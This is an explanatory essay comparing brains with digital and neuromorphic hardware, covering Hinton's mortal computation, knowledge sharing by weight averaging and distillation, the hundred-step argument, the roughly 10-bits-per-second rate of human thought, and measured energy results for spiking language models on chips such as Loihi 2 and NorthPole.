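In a 1998 paper, Sarpeshkar called the brain's hybrid, distributed design an underappreciated reason for its efficiency. This is a plausible explanation of why neurons alternate between graded voltages and spikes, but the analysis concerns the resources that computation uses and doesn't show that an analog machine can do anything a digital one can't.

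### Software that dies with its hardware

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued that analog hardware also gives up the separation of software from hardware. In ordinary computing, chips of the same family carry out a fixed list of basic instructions with identical results, so the same program or set of weights runs on any of them. Hinton calls this kind of computation immortal because the knowledge in the weights survives the destruction of any particular machine. In 2022 he coined the term "mortal computation" for computing without this separation. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) traces the term and tries to define it.

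Getting identical results from different machines requires carefully made chips and enough power to keep every switch reliable. Hinton suggested giving up this consistency. Manufacturers could let devices vary in unknown ways, and each machine could learn weights that suit its own hardware. The machine would be cheaper to build and run, but its weights would be "only useful for that specific hardware instance", so what it had learned would be lost when it broke.

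No two people have the same neurons connected in the same way, so a list of one person's synaptic strengths would mean nothing in another person's brain. Nobody can read such a list from a living brain anyway.

How much energy mortal computation would save is unclear. In a January 2026 lecture, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), Hinton said that a neuron multiplies a voltage by a conductance in one physical step, while a digital multiplication takes about 256 bit operations. That figure is for two 16-bit values, since 16 × 16 = 256. At 16 bits, though, the analog step would use more energy than the digital circuit, because 16 bits is far above the precision where digital becomes more efficient. Analog saves energy only at low precision, and part of that saving comes from keeping the weights in place, which a digital chip can also do.

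Learning is also difficult on analog hardware. To work out the effect of each weight, backpropagation needs an accurate model of what the hardware did. Hinton (2023) wrote in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* that a mortal machine needs a learning method that can use the hardware's analog properties without a good model of them. Learning by random trial meets this requirement but is slow for large networks. Hinton wrote in an abstract for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure found so far for analog hardware.

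### Two ways to pass on knowledge

Digital copies of a model can share what they learn because they start with identical weights. Suppose three copies read different texts, and one weight is 0.50 in each. Training on its own text would raise that weight by 0.03 in the first copy, lower it by 0.01 in the second and raise it by 0.04 in the third. The average change is +0.02, so the weight becomes 0.52 in every copy, and each copy has learned from all three texts. Hinton compares this to a thousand students who take one course each and all end up knowing every course.

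People have no equivalent, because the same change to the same synapse would do different things in different brains. A teacher can only produce words or actions for the student to imitate, and the student's brain has to work out which of its own synapses to change. Hinton calls this "a slow and painful process".

Digital machines can share information much faster than people can. Speech conveys about 10 bits a second, according to research that Olin-Ammentorp cites on how fast people can communicate or act. In a 2026 interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimated that copies of a digital model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their changes. A single fast network link in a data centre carries about 400 billion bits a second.

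Distillation is a method in between, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. The teacher network gives both the token it picks and a probability for every token it might write next. With Hinton's figure of 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the chosen token conveys at most 15 bits, while a full list of probabilities at 8 bits each is 256,000 bits. The table assumes a teacher that writes 100 tokens a second.

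| Method | Bits per second | Time to send a trillion bits |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 10 | about 3,200 years |
| Distillation from full probabilities | 26 million | about 11 hours |
| Sharing weights over one link | 400 billion | 2.5 seconds |

On these figures, sharing weights is about 40 billion times faster than talking. Hinton's own estimate was "millions of times" in the abstract of his June 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, and billions in January 2026.

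Counting bits exaggerates the difference in what each side learns. A sentence can be short because the listener already knows the language and most of the background, so 100 bits can reorganise a great deal of existing knowledge. Learners also watch demonstrations and try things for themselves. Meanwhile, copies trained on similar texts produce similar changes, which makes many of the trillion bits redundant, and most of the 32,000 probabilities are close to zero and carry little information. The real difference may be closer to a factor of millions than tens of billions, but nobody has measured it in terms of useful knowledge.

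Copies of a digital model also share what they learn mostly during training. Averaging the copies' weight changes after every step gives the same result as one machine reading all the texts, and companies already train large models this way across thousands of chips. Once a model is in use, its copies' weights usually stop changing, so they have nothing new to share. If copies learned separately for a long time, simple averaging could fail, because two networks can store the same skill in different weights.

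Hinton had long believed that making AI more like the brain would make it smarter. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he described suddenly realising that digital systems have something "much better than our brains", and he gave weight sharing as the example.

### Analog machines that can be copied

Analog hardware doesn't have to be mortal, because an engineer can train a network on a digital computer and load the weights onto many analog chips, provided the network tolerates small differences between them. Murmann's review mentions training with added noise so that a network doesn't depend on exact values. *LIMO* reports that this type of training, which accounts for the hardware's limits, matches the accuracy of ordinary software on image classification.

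Averaging explains much of this tolerance. If a unit adds 100 inputs of size 1, and each weight is off by a random 5%, the total is off by about 0.5, or half a percent. The error matters more when positive and negative inputs mostly cancel and leave a small total. Errors don't average out if every device on a chip is too strong by the same 5%, though a single correction for the whole chip can fix that.

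When two analog machines differ more, a partial copy may be enough. An engineer measures the stored values in one, writes them roughly into the other, and trains the second machine briefly to adjust to its own parts. Unlike synapses, memristors have known positions in a grid, and the engineer can measure how strongly each one conducts by applying a small test voltage. The copy would lose some detail, but the new machine would start with most of what the old one had learned.

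These methods give up some of what Hinton hoped to gain. Devices must be similar enough for one set of weights to work in all of them, which rules out the cheapest and most erratic manufacturing. Dharmendra Modha, chief scientist of IBM's brain-inspired computing group, gave a related reason for making its TrueNorth chip digital. He explained in *Building a Brain May Mean Going Analog*, in Communications of the ACM, that IBM trained networks on a separate system, so the chip had to match the software exactly, which leakage makes hard for analog circuits.

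Distillation works even between machines with completely different internals, because the student needs only the teacher's outputs. Human teaching is slow more because of speech than because of analog hardware, since two mortal machines joined by a cable could exchange probabilities millions of times faster than people talk. Each new mortal machine would still have to be trained separately.

### Whether a learner could gain from being impossible to copy

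Most of the claimed benefits of mortal computation come from its cheap hardware, and the drawback is that its knowledge can't be copied. Some argue that the link between knowledge and body is valuable in itself. *Mortal Computation* (2023) suggests that artificial general intelligence may require computation that is inseparable from its hardware, but this claim depends on wider arguments about living things.

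The best argument for a direct benefit is variety. Learners that can't share weights have to find their own solutions, so they make different mistakes. Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right about 84% of the time. Five identical copies of a model that give the same answer are still right only 70% of the time, and they share the same flaws. A bad idea is also less likely to spread to everyone in a society of separate learners.

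Slow teaching might also help. A teacher who can send only a few words has to work out what matters, and a student who rebuilds an idea from those words may understand it better or drop some of the teacher's mistakes. But an engineer can train several digital models on different data, or train a small model on a larger one's explanations, and still be able to copy any of them. The argument that scarce energy produces better codes has the same weakness.

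A copyable learner can behave like an uncopyable one whenever that is useful, but the reverse isn't possible. For a single learner, being impossible to copy therefore seems to be only a disadvantage, apart from any savings on hardware. This is less clear for a population, because people tend to use an option that is cheap and convenient. If everyone runs copies of the best available model, variety may disappear even though nobody intended this, whereas brains stay varied because they can't be copied.

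## Slow signals and the speed of thought

People share what they know at only about 10 bits a second, and one possible reason is that neurons are slow. A neuron can fire up to about 1,000 times a second, and usually fires far less often, while a chip's clock ticks one to two billion times a second. Spikes travel at 1 to 100 metres a second, while signals in a chip's wires travel at up to a third of the speed of light.

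The human brain is about 15 centimetres long. A spike crosses it in 1.5 milliseconds on a fast axon and in 150 milliseconds on a slow one. Signals in chips and fast axons travel similar distances in one step. In one tick of a 1.75 GHz clock, a chip's signal moving at a third of light speed travels about 6 centimetres, and in the millisecond that a spike lasts, the fastest axons carry it about 10 centimetres. But the chip's steps are about a million times shorter, and this advantage matters most for tasks that need many steps one after another.

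### The hundred-step argument

Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard drew a consequence from these numbers in 1982. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, put it as follows. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs. If each step takes 5 milliseconds, the brain has time for

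500 ÷ 5 = 100 steps

in sequence. The best AI programs of the time were less general and needed millions of steps. Feldman and colleagues added that a neuron can send only a few bits in such a short time, so the brain's knowledge has to be in the connections between neurons and can't travel in the messages.

The hundred-step rule limits how long a chain of steps can be, but not how much the brain does at each step. Adding 1,000 numbers one at a time takes 999 steps. A team that adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, needs only 10, and a neuron with 1,000 synapses does it in one. Other tasks can't be shortened this way. In a treasure hunt where each clue gives the location of the next, a thousand helpers are no faster than one. The rule implies that quick judgements are more like the addition than the treasure hunt.

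Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, tightened the limit for vision. They showed people unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked them to respond only if the picture contained an animal. Electrical recordings from the scalp differed between pictures with and without animals after about 150 milliseconds, so the brain had done the necessary visual processing by then. At 5 milliseconds a step, that allows at most 30 steps, and the actual number is lower because the eye's response and travel along axons take some of the time.

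If there are about ten stages, each has 15 milliseconds. A neuron firing 50 times a second, which is a strong response, produces less than one spike in that time. That is too short to measure one neuron's firing rate, so the next stage has to rely on many neurons at once or on which of them fire first.

Practice doesn't seem to speed up visual categorization. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization* (Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues, 2001), people who had trained on a set of photographs for three weeks judged new scenes just as fast as the familiar ones. Individual stages are quick, however. In *The time course of visual processing*, a second image interrupted the processing of the first, and accuracy stopped improving once the gap between them reached 40 to 60 milliseconds.

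Treves, Rolls and Simmen (1997) analysed a model memory network whose neurons feed signals back to one another and concluded that such loops might be fast enough to fit within these timings, which seem too short for any back-and-forth. Malyshev's measurements also support this possibility, since the combined firing of a group of neurons can change within 2.5 milliseconds. The number of steps in a glance is therefore uncertain by a factor of several, but it is still far smaller than the millions in an ordinary program.

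Artificial networks have since done this kind of task in a short chain of steps. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, had 650,000 units in only eight layers. Slow parts seem to be a small handicap in recognising pictures, as long as there are very many of them.

### A large slow memory or a small fast one

Jacob Cannell argued in his essay on brain efficiency that slowness is a good choice for a machine with little power. Each use of a weight takes energy, so a fixed power supply allows a fixed number of uses per second. Suppose it allows 10¹⁴ uses per second, near the lower end of his estimate for the brain. A machine could then use 10¹⁴ weights once a second each, like the brain, or 10⁸ weights a million times a second each, like a GPU working from its fastest memory, which holds about 10⁸ bytes.

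Cannell thought the large memory was more useful because a learner has to store at least what it has experienced. He estimated that the senses deliver about a million bits a second after compression, or 10¹⁵ bits over a billion seconds (32 years). The brain's 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, at about 5 bits each, also hold 10¹⁵ bits. He considered the match "probably not a coincidence".

His main example asks what it would take to run a network as large as the brain on the GPUs of 2021:

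1. With one byte for each synapse, the network needs about 10¹⁴ bytes. A leading GPU held about 80 gigabytes, so it takes more than 1,000 GPUs just to store the weights.
2. Each GPU could do around 10¹⁴ multiplications a second, roughly as many as the synaptic operations in one brain. Together they could do the work of about 1,000 brains.
3. A single mind can't use all this capacity. To think 1,000 times faster, it would have to read every weight 1,000 times as often, and reading memory is already the slowest part of the job.
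4. Copies of the same mind can share each reading through batching, so the GPUs would run about 1,000 copies at roughly human speed.

Newer chips have increased the imbalance. At 4 bits per weight, the same network fits on about 170 Rubin chips. At their rated speed, those chips could do the synaptic work of about 40,000 brains with 10¹⁴ synapses each, though no real program would reach that speed.

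The example explains why chips favour many copies, but "can't" is too strong for the third step. If engineers split a model over twice as many chips, each chip has half as many weights to read and finishes in half the time. They can keep doing this until messages between the chips become the slowest part. A faster mind is therefore possible but wasteful, because most of the arithmetic circuits sit idle.

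Cannell's own figures for a machine that stores weights where it uses them, as the brain does, lead to a similar conclusion. He estimated that it would use about 10 watts at the brain's speed and about 10 kilowatts at 1,000 times that speed, when it would give off about as much heat per square centimetre as a GPU. No animal could get that much energy, but a company could easily pay for it, as it could for Byrnes's imagined 20-kilowatt machine. Nobody has built such a machine at the scale of a brain, and the main obstacle is engineering.

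A simpler explanation for slow neurons is that evolution may have had nothing faster to work with than ion channels, which take a fraction of a millisecond or more to open and close. If so, the trade-off between speed and memory would explain why slowness did little harm, but not how it arose.

### Algorithms that need many steps in sequence

Cannell went further and claimed that the brain uses close to the smallest possible number of steps to think. If so, a machine could think much faster only by having a faster clock, not by taking fewer steps. A reader who commented on the essay replied that step count is only one measure of efficiency. For example, a method of processing images might need far fewer operations in total but take 1,000 steps in sequence. Evolution couldn't have used it, because an animal would wait several seconds to see anything, but engineers could.

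The commenter's analogy was a program that has to find the sine of an angle. With only two clock cycles, the program has no time to calculate, so it has to look the answer up in a table. A table with a 4-byte answer for every 32-bit input would take up about 17 gigabytes. With 200 cycles, the program can use a short formula that needs almost no memory. A brain that has to answer in a hundred steps may likewise store a great deal that a faster machine could work out when needed.

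Cannell answered that counting operations leaves out the energy for moving data. Sequential programs tend to fetch values from a distant memory, while a parallel machine can keep each value beside the circuit that uses it. This argument works well for tasks such as vision, which involve a lot of data, but is weaker for long chains of reasoning over little data, because a processor can keep everything it needs close by. The commenter also pointed out that a machine could combine a large parallel network with a small, fast sequential processor.

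People already have something like this when they use a laptop, but they have to type the question and read the answer. A language model that writes and runs its own programs makes the same exchange much faster. Nobody knows which parts of general intelligence, if any, would benefit from long chains of fast steps inside the network itself. There is no reason to expect a gain in image recognition. Planning and mathematics are better candidates, because later steps often depend on earlier ones.

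Language models already work through long chains of steps when they write, because they produce one token at a time and each depends on the tokens before it. Qwen 3 32B passes every token through 64 layers. Chung and colleagues measured an average length of about 7,000 tokens for problem-solving, and a reply of that length would take the model through about 450,000 layers in sequence. At 5 milliseconds a step, a brain would need about 37 minutes for that many steps, although a layer and a neural step are not equivalent. Longer chains do seem to help, since most models in Yang and Armour's tests scored higher with reasoning switched on, but the gain could come from the extra steps, from writing down intermediate results, or from both.

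Chips have much faster parts than brains, but this gives models only a modest lead in speed, because a chip has to work through its weights in blocks while a brain's synapses all work at the same time. If 32 TPU v4 chips take 10 milliseconds to read a model's 200 billion weights, the model can write at most 100 tokens a second. That is 3,000 words a minute, or 15 times the pace of conversation. Small models are faster. Qwen3-1.7B, running alone on a B300, produced about 465 tokens a second.

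### Ten bits a second

The speed of a single spike or step doesn't tell us how fast a whole person thinks. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated this by measuring behaviour in bits. They counted only differences that matter to the task, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder doesn't. An expert typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives

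2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

When expert typists have to copy random letters, their speed drops sharply, which suggests that they rely on this predictability.

Slow fingers could explain the figure for typing, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, taking in 11.8 bits a second, then solved it in about the same time. If the hands were the main limit, solving the cube should have taken much longer than studying it.

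| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing which key to press when a light comes on | about 5 |
| Tetris at the highest rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The senses take in far more than the 10 bits a second at which people think and act. A single cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the 6 million cones in one eye could transmit 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister divided a round figure of 1 billion bits a second by 10 and got a ratio of 100 million, which they think may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

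The size of the ratio depends on where one measures. Zheng and Meister estimate that the million fibres leaving the eye carry at most about 100 million bits a second. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite recordings from guinea pigs that, scaled up to the human eye, give about 10 million, which makes the ratio a million. A large ratio isn't strange in itself, because choosing one option from a detailed scene always discards most of the detail. AlexNet, for example, reduced a 1.2-million-bit image to a 10-bit choice. It is harder to explain why a brain with room for many such networks makes so few choices at a time.

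### What the figure leaves out

The estimate of 39 bits a second for speech, which looks like the clearest exception, measures how unpredictable the sounds are and includes much of the redundancy that vocabulary and grammar create. Zheng and Meister note that the true rate must be lower, and they estimate 13 bits a second for a narrator speaking 160 words a minute. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites a separate estimate, also about 13, for speech measured in words. The estimates therefore differ mostly in what they count. Even the higher figure would make people four times as fast, which hardly affects a gap of a million or more.

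Movement is a more serious omission. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argued in a published comment that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of the body. They said this control uses most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei told The New York Times in December 2024 that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He still found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

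The objection is strong because small adjustments matter when someone is about to fall, so they meet Zheng and Meister's own test of relevance to the task. But nobody has yet quantified them. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Turning one face of a Rubik's cube takes a single decision, and the spinal cord, the cerebellum, touch and the mechanics of the cube handle the rest. On this view, the 10 bits per second measure how fast people choose between actions and leave out most of the work of carrying them out.

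The low rate also casts some doubt on Cannell's reason for a large memory. A person who memorised 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, less than 4 gigabytes. Cannell's estimate of a lifetime's experience, which counted what reaches the senses, is roughly 30,000 times larger. Zheng and Meister conclude that synapses have far more capacity than the brain needs. The memory needed is probably between the two estimates, because learning to see or walk may store more than anyone could recite. Artificial networks also give some reason to doubt the lower figure, because models of a few gigabytes are much less reliable than large ones. However, current training methods may use the models' memory inefficiently.

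### Slow neurons or one train of thought

Zheng and Meister argue that noisy or inefficient neurons don't explain the limit on the speed of thought. They estimate that a neuron transmits about 2 bits per spike, so one cortical neuron firing a few times a second can match the information rate of a whole person's behavior. They also find little evidence that the brain keeps many spare copies of the same neuron to guard against errors.

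Psychologists often propose that mental tasks compete for some limited resource, but they haven't identified it. A realistic model of a simple decision needs only 2,000 neurons, and a fruit fly manages flight, navigation and courtship with fewer than 200,000. The human prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and decisions, has about a billion, roughly 5,000 times as many as the fly.

Zheng and Meister attribute much of the gap to the senses processing many things in parallel while deliberate thought deals with one at a time. A person at a party can follow only one conversation, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues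 (2016) tried to directly measure the capacity of the process that selects and prioritises information. They varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long people saw them, and estimated that this process handles only 3 to 4 bits a second.

The best explanation for a single train of thought may be evolutionary. Early nervous systems steered an animal towards food, and an animal can move in only one direction at a time. Human thought may have inherited this limit. That makes sense for actions, since two independent plans would need the same pair of hands, but it doesn't explain why a chess player can't compare ten lines of play at once. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister suggested, as an idea to test, that the prefrontal cortex may need its billion neurons to switch rapidly between tasks, such as checking the road, the mirrors and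 the speedometer. This would explain the number of neurons more directly than the low rate of thought.

Hardware still matters, because the rate depends on both the number of choices a second and the information in each. In reading, the eyes rest on each spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and take in 7 to 9 letters. At about 1 bit a letter, that gives Zheng and Meister's figure of 28 to 45 bits a second. The rate might double if neurons worked twice as fast with the same wiring, since each glance could take half as long, and it would also double if the brain could read two passages at once with the same neurons. Slow neurons limit how quickly the brain can make a single judgement, and its organisation limits how many it can make at the same time. Since neurons in the senses handle far more in parallel, organisation seems to account for most of the gap.

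The body may also set the speed of thought. Brain rhythms have similar frequencies in mammals whose brains differ several thousandfold in volume, and larger brains seem to keep time by using a few thick, fast axons over long distances. Jiang describes a proposal by the neuroscientist György Buzsáki to explain this similarity. Buzsáki suggested that muscles, whose proteins are much the same in all mammals, set the timescale that the brain has to match. If so, faster neurons would have been little use to an animal whose limbs couldn't keep up. Jiang also points out that all the measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so a faster stream of thought inside the head remains possible, though nobody has found one.

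Software can get around the limit of one stream by running more copies. When the B300 served sixteen users, it produced 2,346 tokens a second, or nearly 6,000 bits a second by the measure that gives a typist 10. Sixteen copies can work on independent parts of a problem at the same time, but if each step needs the result of the one before, they are no faster than one copy.

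## Results from chips and AI models built on neural principles

Engineers have built chips and AI models that copy the brain's spikes, analog circuits, low precision, dendrites and noise, and its placement of memory beside computation. They call the chips neuromorphic. Reported energy savings range from none to more than fortyfold. Much of that range depends on whether researchers measured energy on a chip or calculated it by counting operations, and on which conventional machine they chose for comparison.

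### Numbers as spikes

A unit in a typical spiking network keeps a running total that represents a neuron's voltage. At each time step, it adds the weights of the inputs that have just spiked. If the total reaches a threshold, the unit sends a spike and subtracts the threshold from the total. Since a spike is either present or absent, the unit adds weights without multiplying. It does no work for silent inputs, an approach engineers call event-driven computing. In *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026), Oliver Rhodes, who works on neuromorphic systems at the University of Manchester, says his group puts processors to sleep when no spikes are arriving.

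One spike carries very little information, so these networks usually convey a number by how many spikes a unit sends over T time steps, which allows T + 1 values. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, used this to pair each spiking network with an ordinary one of equal precision. A network with 15 steps can express 16 values, so its partner uses 4-bit numbers. To convey 7, a unit in the ordinary network sends 4 bits once, and each receiver fetches one weight and multiplies. The spiking unit sends seven spikes, and each receiver may have to fetch and add the same weight seven times. Each extra bit of precision roughly doubles the number of steps.

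If arithmetic were the only cost, the spiking network would use less energy when

T × s < k × (1 − z),

where s is the fraction of steps in which an average input spikes, k is the energy of a MAC divided by that of an addition, and z is the fraction of values that are zero in the ordinary network. But fetching weights and moving signals take energy too, and a lone spike needs an address and routing just as a larger message does. Once Yan and colleagues included these costs, a spiking network with five steps won only if its inputs spiked in fewer than 5.7% of steps. That is about 0.29 spikes per input. *Sustainable AI* (2025) put the break-even at about 0.4 spikes per synapse, using a different model of the hardware.

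Cortical neurons are probably well inside this range. At 0.7 spikes a second, a neuron fires in about 1.4% of 20-millisecond intervals, and its synapses store their own weights, so the weights don't have to be fetched. Neurons in spiking language models fire in a much larger share of time steps.

### Energy by counting operations

Engineers can convert a trained network into a spiking one, or train a spiking network directly by replacing the abrupt threshold with a smooth approximation during learning. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that conversion preserves accuracy but typically needs many time steps. It names SpikeGPT, whose larger version has 216 million weights, as the first fully spiking model that generates text. Newer models are far larger. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) describes two earlier models from its own project, with 7 and 76 billion weights,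 and reports a "theoretical" energy saving of more than 40 times for the smaller one compared with 16-bit multiplication. The team built both for hardware from MetaX, a Chinese GPU maker.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, explain their estimates in enough detail to show where such savings come from. They converted several Llama and Qwen models so that each unit sends positive or negative spikes over eight steps. They then counted operations and assumed 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a MAC and 0.9 for an addition, figures for 32-bit arithmetic on an old manufacturing process. For the same work, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights comes out at 31.8 joules in its original form, 3.97 joules with 4-bit numbers and 0.67 joules with spikes. The overall saving has three parts:

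47 ≈ 8 × 1.15 × 5.1

The 8 comes from counting a 4-bit operation as an eighth of a full-precision one, a saving available to any chip with 4-bit arithmetic. The 1.15 reflects a smaller count of operations. The 5.1 is the assumed ratio between a MAC and an addition, and it accounts for nearly all the advantage over the 4-bit model. That ratio is too high at low precision. By a rough count of adder circuits, multiplying two 4-bit numbers and adding the result to a 24-bit total takes only about 1.5 times as much circuitry as the addition alone. With 1.5 in place of 5.1, the advantage of spikes over the 4-bit model would be a factor of 1.7.

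Reading weights from memory could easily erase that saving. Inputs in the converted model spike in about 22% of the eight steps, or 1.7 times each, which is several times both break-even figures. *STEP* (2025) assumes that reading one bit from a 16-megabyte memory on the chip takes 3.12 picojoules, so reading a 4-bit weight takes about 12.5 picojoules, or 14 times as much as an addition. It also compared spiking and low-precision versions of the transformer, the standard design for language models. The spiking version used slightly less energy for arithmetic but more in total. Xu and colleagues point out that on some chips, a burst of spikes could share a single fetch of the weight, which would remove much of the problem, but they did not test this on a chip.

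Their models also show how much energy it takes to convey values precisely by counting spikes. The table gives results for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on a set of school maths problems.

| Version | Time steps | Problems solved | Estimated energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 48.6% | 36.7 joules |
| Spiking, 4-bit weights | 8 | 18.8% | 0.75 joules |
| Spiking, 4-bit weights | 16 | 31.8% | 1.5 joules |
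| Spiking, 6-bit weights | 32 | 46.6% | 4.6 joules |

The spiking model nearly matches the original only after its estimated energy use rises sixfold. The gap in scores is smaller on easier question-answering tests, where the spiking Llama 2 averaged 66.4 with eight steps, compared with 70.4 for the original.

On an ordinary GPU, a spiking model can use more energy than a conventional one. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) reports about 2.8 joules per token for a spiking model with 194 million weights and 0.9 joules for a GPT-2 model of similar size. The GPU drew less power when it ran the spiking model but took four times as long. These figures are rough because they rely on one power reading after each run. *SymbolicLight V1* gives no estimate for neuromorphic hardware, because most of the model's main operations still take ordinary numbers as input rather than spikes.

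### Energy measured on neuromorphic chips

Among neuromorphic chips, Intel's Loihi 2 has the best-documented language model. It has 120 cores, each with its own memory and room for up to 8,192 neurons, and the cores exchange only non-zero messages. The largest Loihi 2 system, Hala Point, joins 1,152 chips and can hold about a billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Manchester's SpiNNaker has a million small processors, and Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University announced in 2025, has about 2 billion neurons. These counts measure the size of network each system can hold and don't show how well it performs.

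Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a language model with 370 million weights. Every weight is −1, 0 or +1 times a shared scale, so the chip can subtract, skip or add instead of multiplying. The team first ran one of the model's 24 blocks on one chip and estimated the power and speed of the whole model. Then they ran all the blocks on 24 chips. The full system drew about four times the estimated power and ran 1.7 times slower than estimated, so it used almost seven times the estimated energy per token.

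| System and model | Millijoules per token | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 370 million weights | 59 | calculated from one chip |
| Loihi 2, same model | 405 | measured on 24 chips |
| Loihi 2, same model with more zeros | 75 | extrapolated from the 24 chips |
| Jetson Orin Nano, 400 million weights | 719 | measured, best case |
| Jetson Orin Nano, 500 million weights | 785 | measured, best case |

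The Jetson is a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. Loihi 2 used 44% less energy than the better Jetson result and generated text almost three times as fast. This is a real gain, but far less than fortyfold. Part of the gain may come from the choice of baseline, since the Jetson used 16-bit numbers. The Loihi model was also less capable, averaging 39.6 on six language tests against 51.1 for the Qwen2 model with 500 million weights. The Loihi figure also excludes the layers that turn tokens into the model's internal numbers and back, which would need about seven more chips.

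Abreu and colleagues also ran their model on an H100, a data-centre GPU, which used around 10 joules per token, 25 times as much as Loihi 2. The H100 was probably running poorly suited software. It produced only 13 tokens a second, whereas the newer B300 that Manohararajah and Thangarasa tested produced 465 with a model more than four times as large, and the newer chip can't explain most of that 35-fold difference. With sixteen users, the B300 used 347 millijoules per token, less than Loihi 2 needed for its much smaller model. When reading a prompt, an H100 can process many tokens together, and with 16,000 tokens it used a quarter of Loihi 2's energy per token.

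Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, tried to use the chip's ability to skip work. They retrained the same model so that each layer sets small signals to zero, with a cut-off that it learns. A zero signal makes a whole column of weights irrelevant, so the chip needs neither to fetch nor to use it. This removed 80% of the MACs, and the average score on reasoning tests fell from 41.9 to 39.7. They calculated the gain from the MACs that remain and from lighter traffic between chips:

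(1 ÷ 0.20) × 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.67) ≈ 5.4

Dividing 405 by 5.4 gives the 75 millijoules in the table. The skipped work is real, but the energy figure is a projection, and the earlier projection from a single chip was far too optimistic. GPUs gain little from such scattered zeros because they fetch data in continuous blocks and run their calculations in lockstep. Picking out the useful values usually takes more time than skipping the others saves.

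The neuromorphic language model with the best measurements does not use single-bit signals, the most distinctive feature of spiking. Loihi 2 can attach a whole number to each message, and both versions of the model send 8-bit or 16-bit values. The features they borrow from neurons are local memory and sending messages only when there is something to send.

Event-driven chips do better when data arrive a little at a time and must be processed immediately. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) compared Loihi 2 with a Jetson on removing noise from live audio. Handling one time step at a time, Loihi 2 used 1.1 millijoules per step and the Jetson 36.5, a 32-fold difference. Letting the Jetson batch ten steps cut the difference to about threefold, but a device that must respond at once can't batch freely. The Jetson also used 32-bit numbers,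 so some of the threefold difference may come from precision.

### Memory beside the arithmetic

Rhodes described the separate memory of a standard computer as the other main thing his field tries to avoid. The obstacle is space. Olin-Ammentorp notes that the fast memory that engineers put beside arithmetic circuits takes six transistors per bit and has hardly shrunk in recent generations of chips. A model with 10 billion 8-bit weights would need

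10¹⁰ × 8 × 6 = 480 billion transistors,

more than the 336 billion on a whole Rubin accelerator, before any arithmetic. Engineers therefore spread the weights over many chips or, as Cerebras does, make one chip out of an entire silicon wafer. Even a Cerebras machine may need outside memory for a large model.

Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM built the TrueNorth chip with spikes and local memory. In its later chip, NorthPole, the group kept local memory, dropped spikes and used low-precision arithmetic. In 2024 IBM reported that 16 NorthPole cards ran a language model with 3 billion weights at 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts. That is about 24 millijoules per token, a fourteenth of what the B300 used for a smaller model with sixteen users. The true ratio is uncertain because the conversations differed in length and the NorthPole figure covers only the cards. Still, this result and Exstill's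 simulated chip both indicate that keeping weights in place saves a lot of energy when the model fits in local memory.

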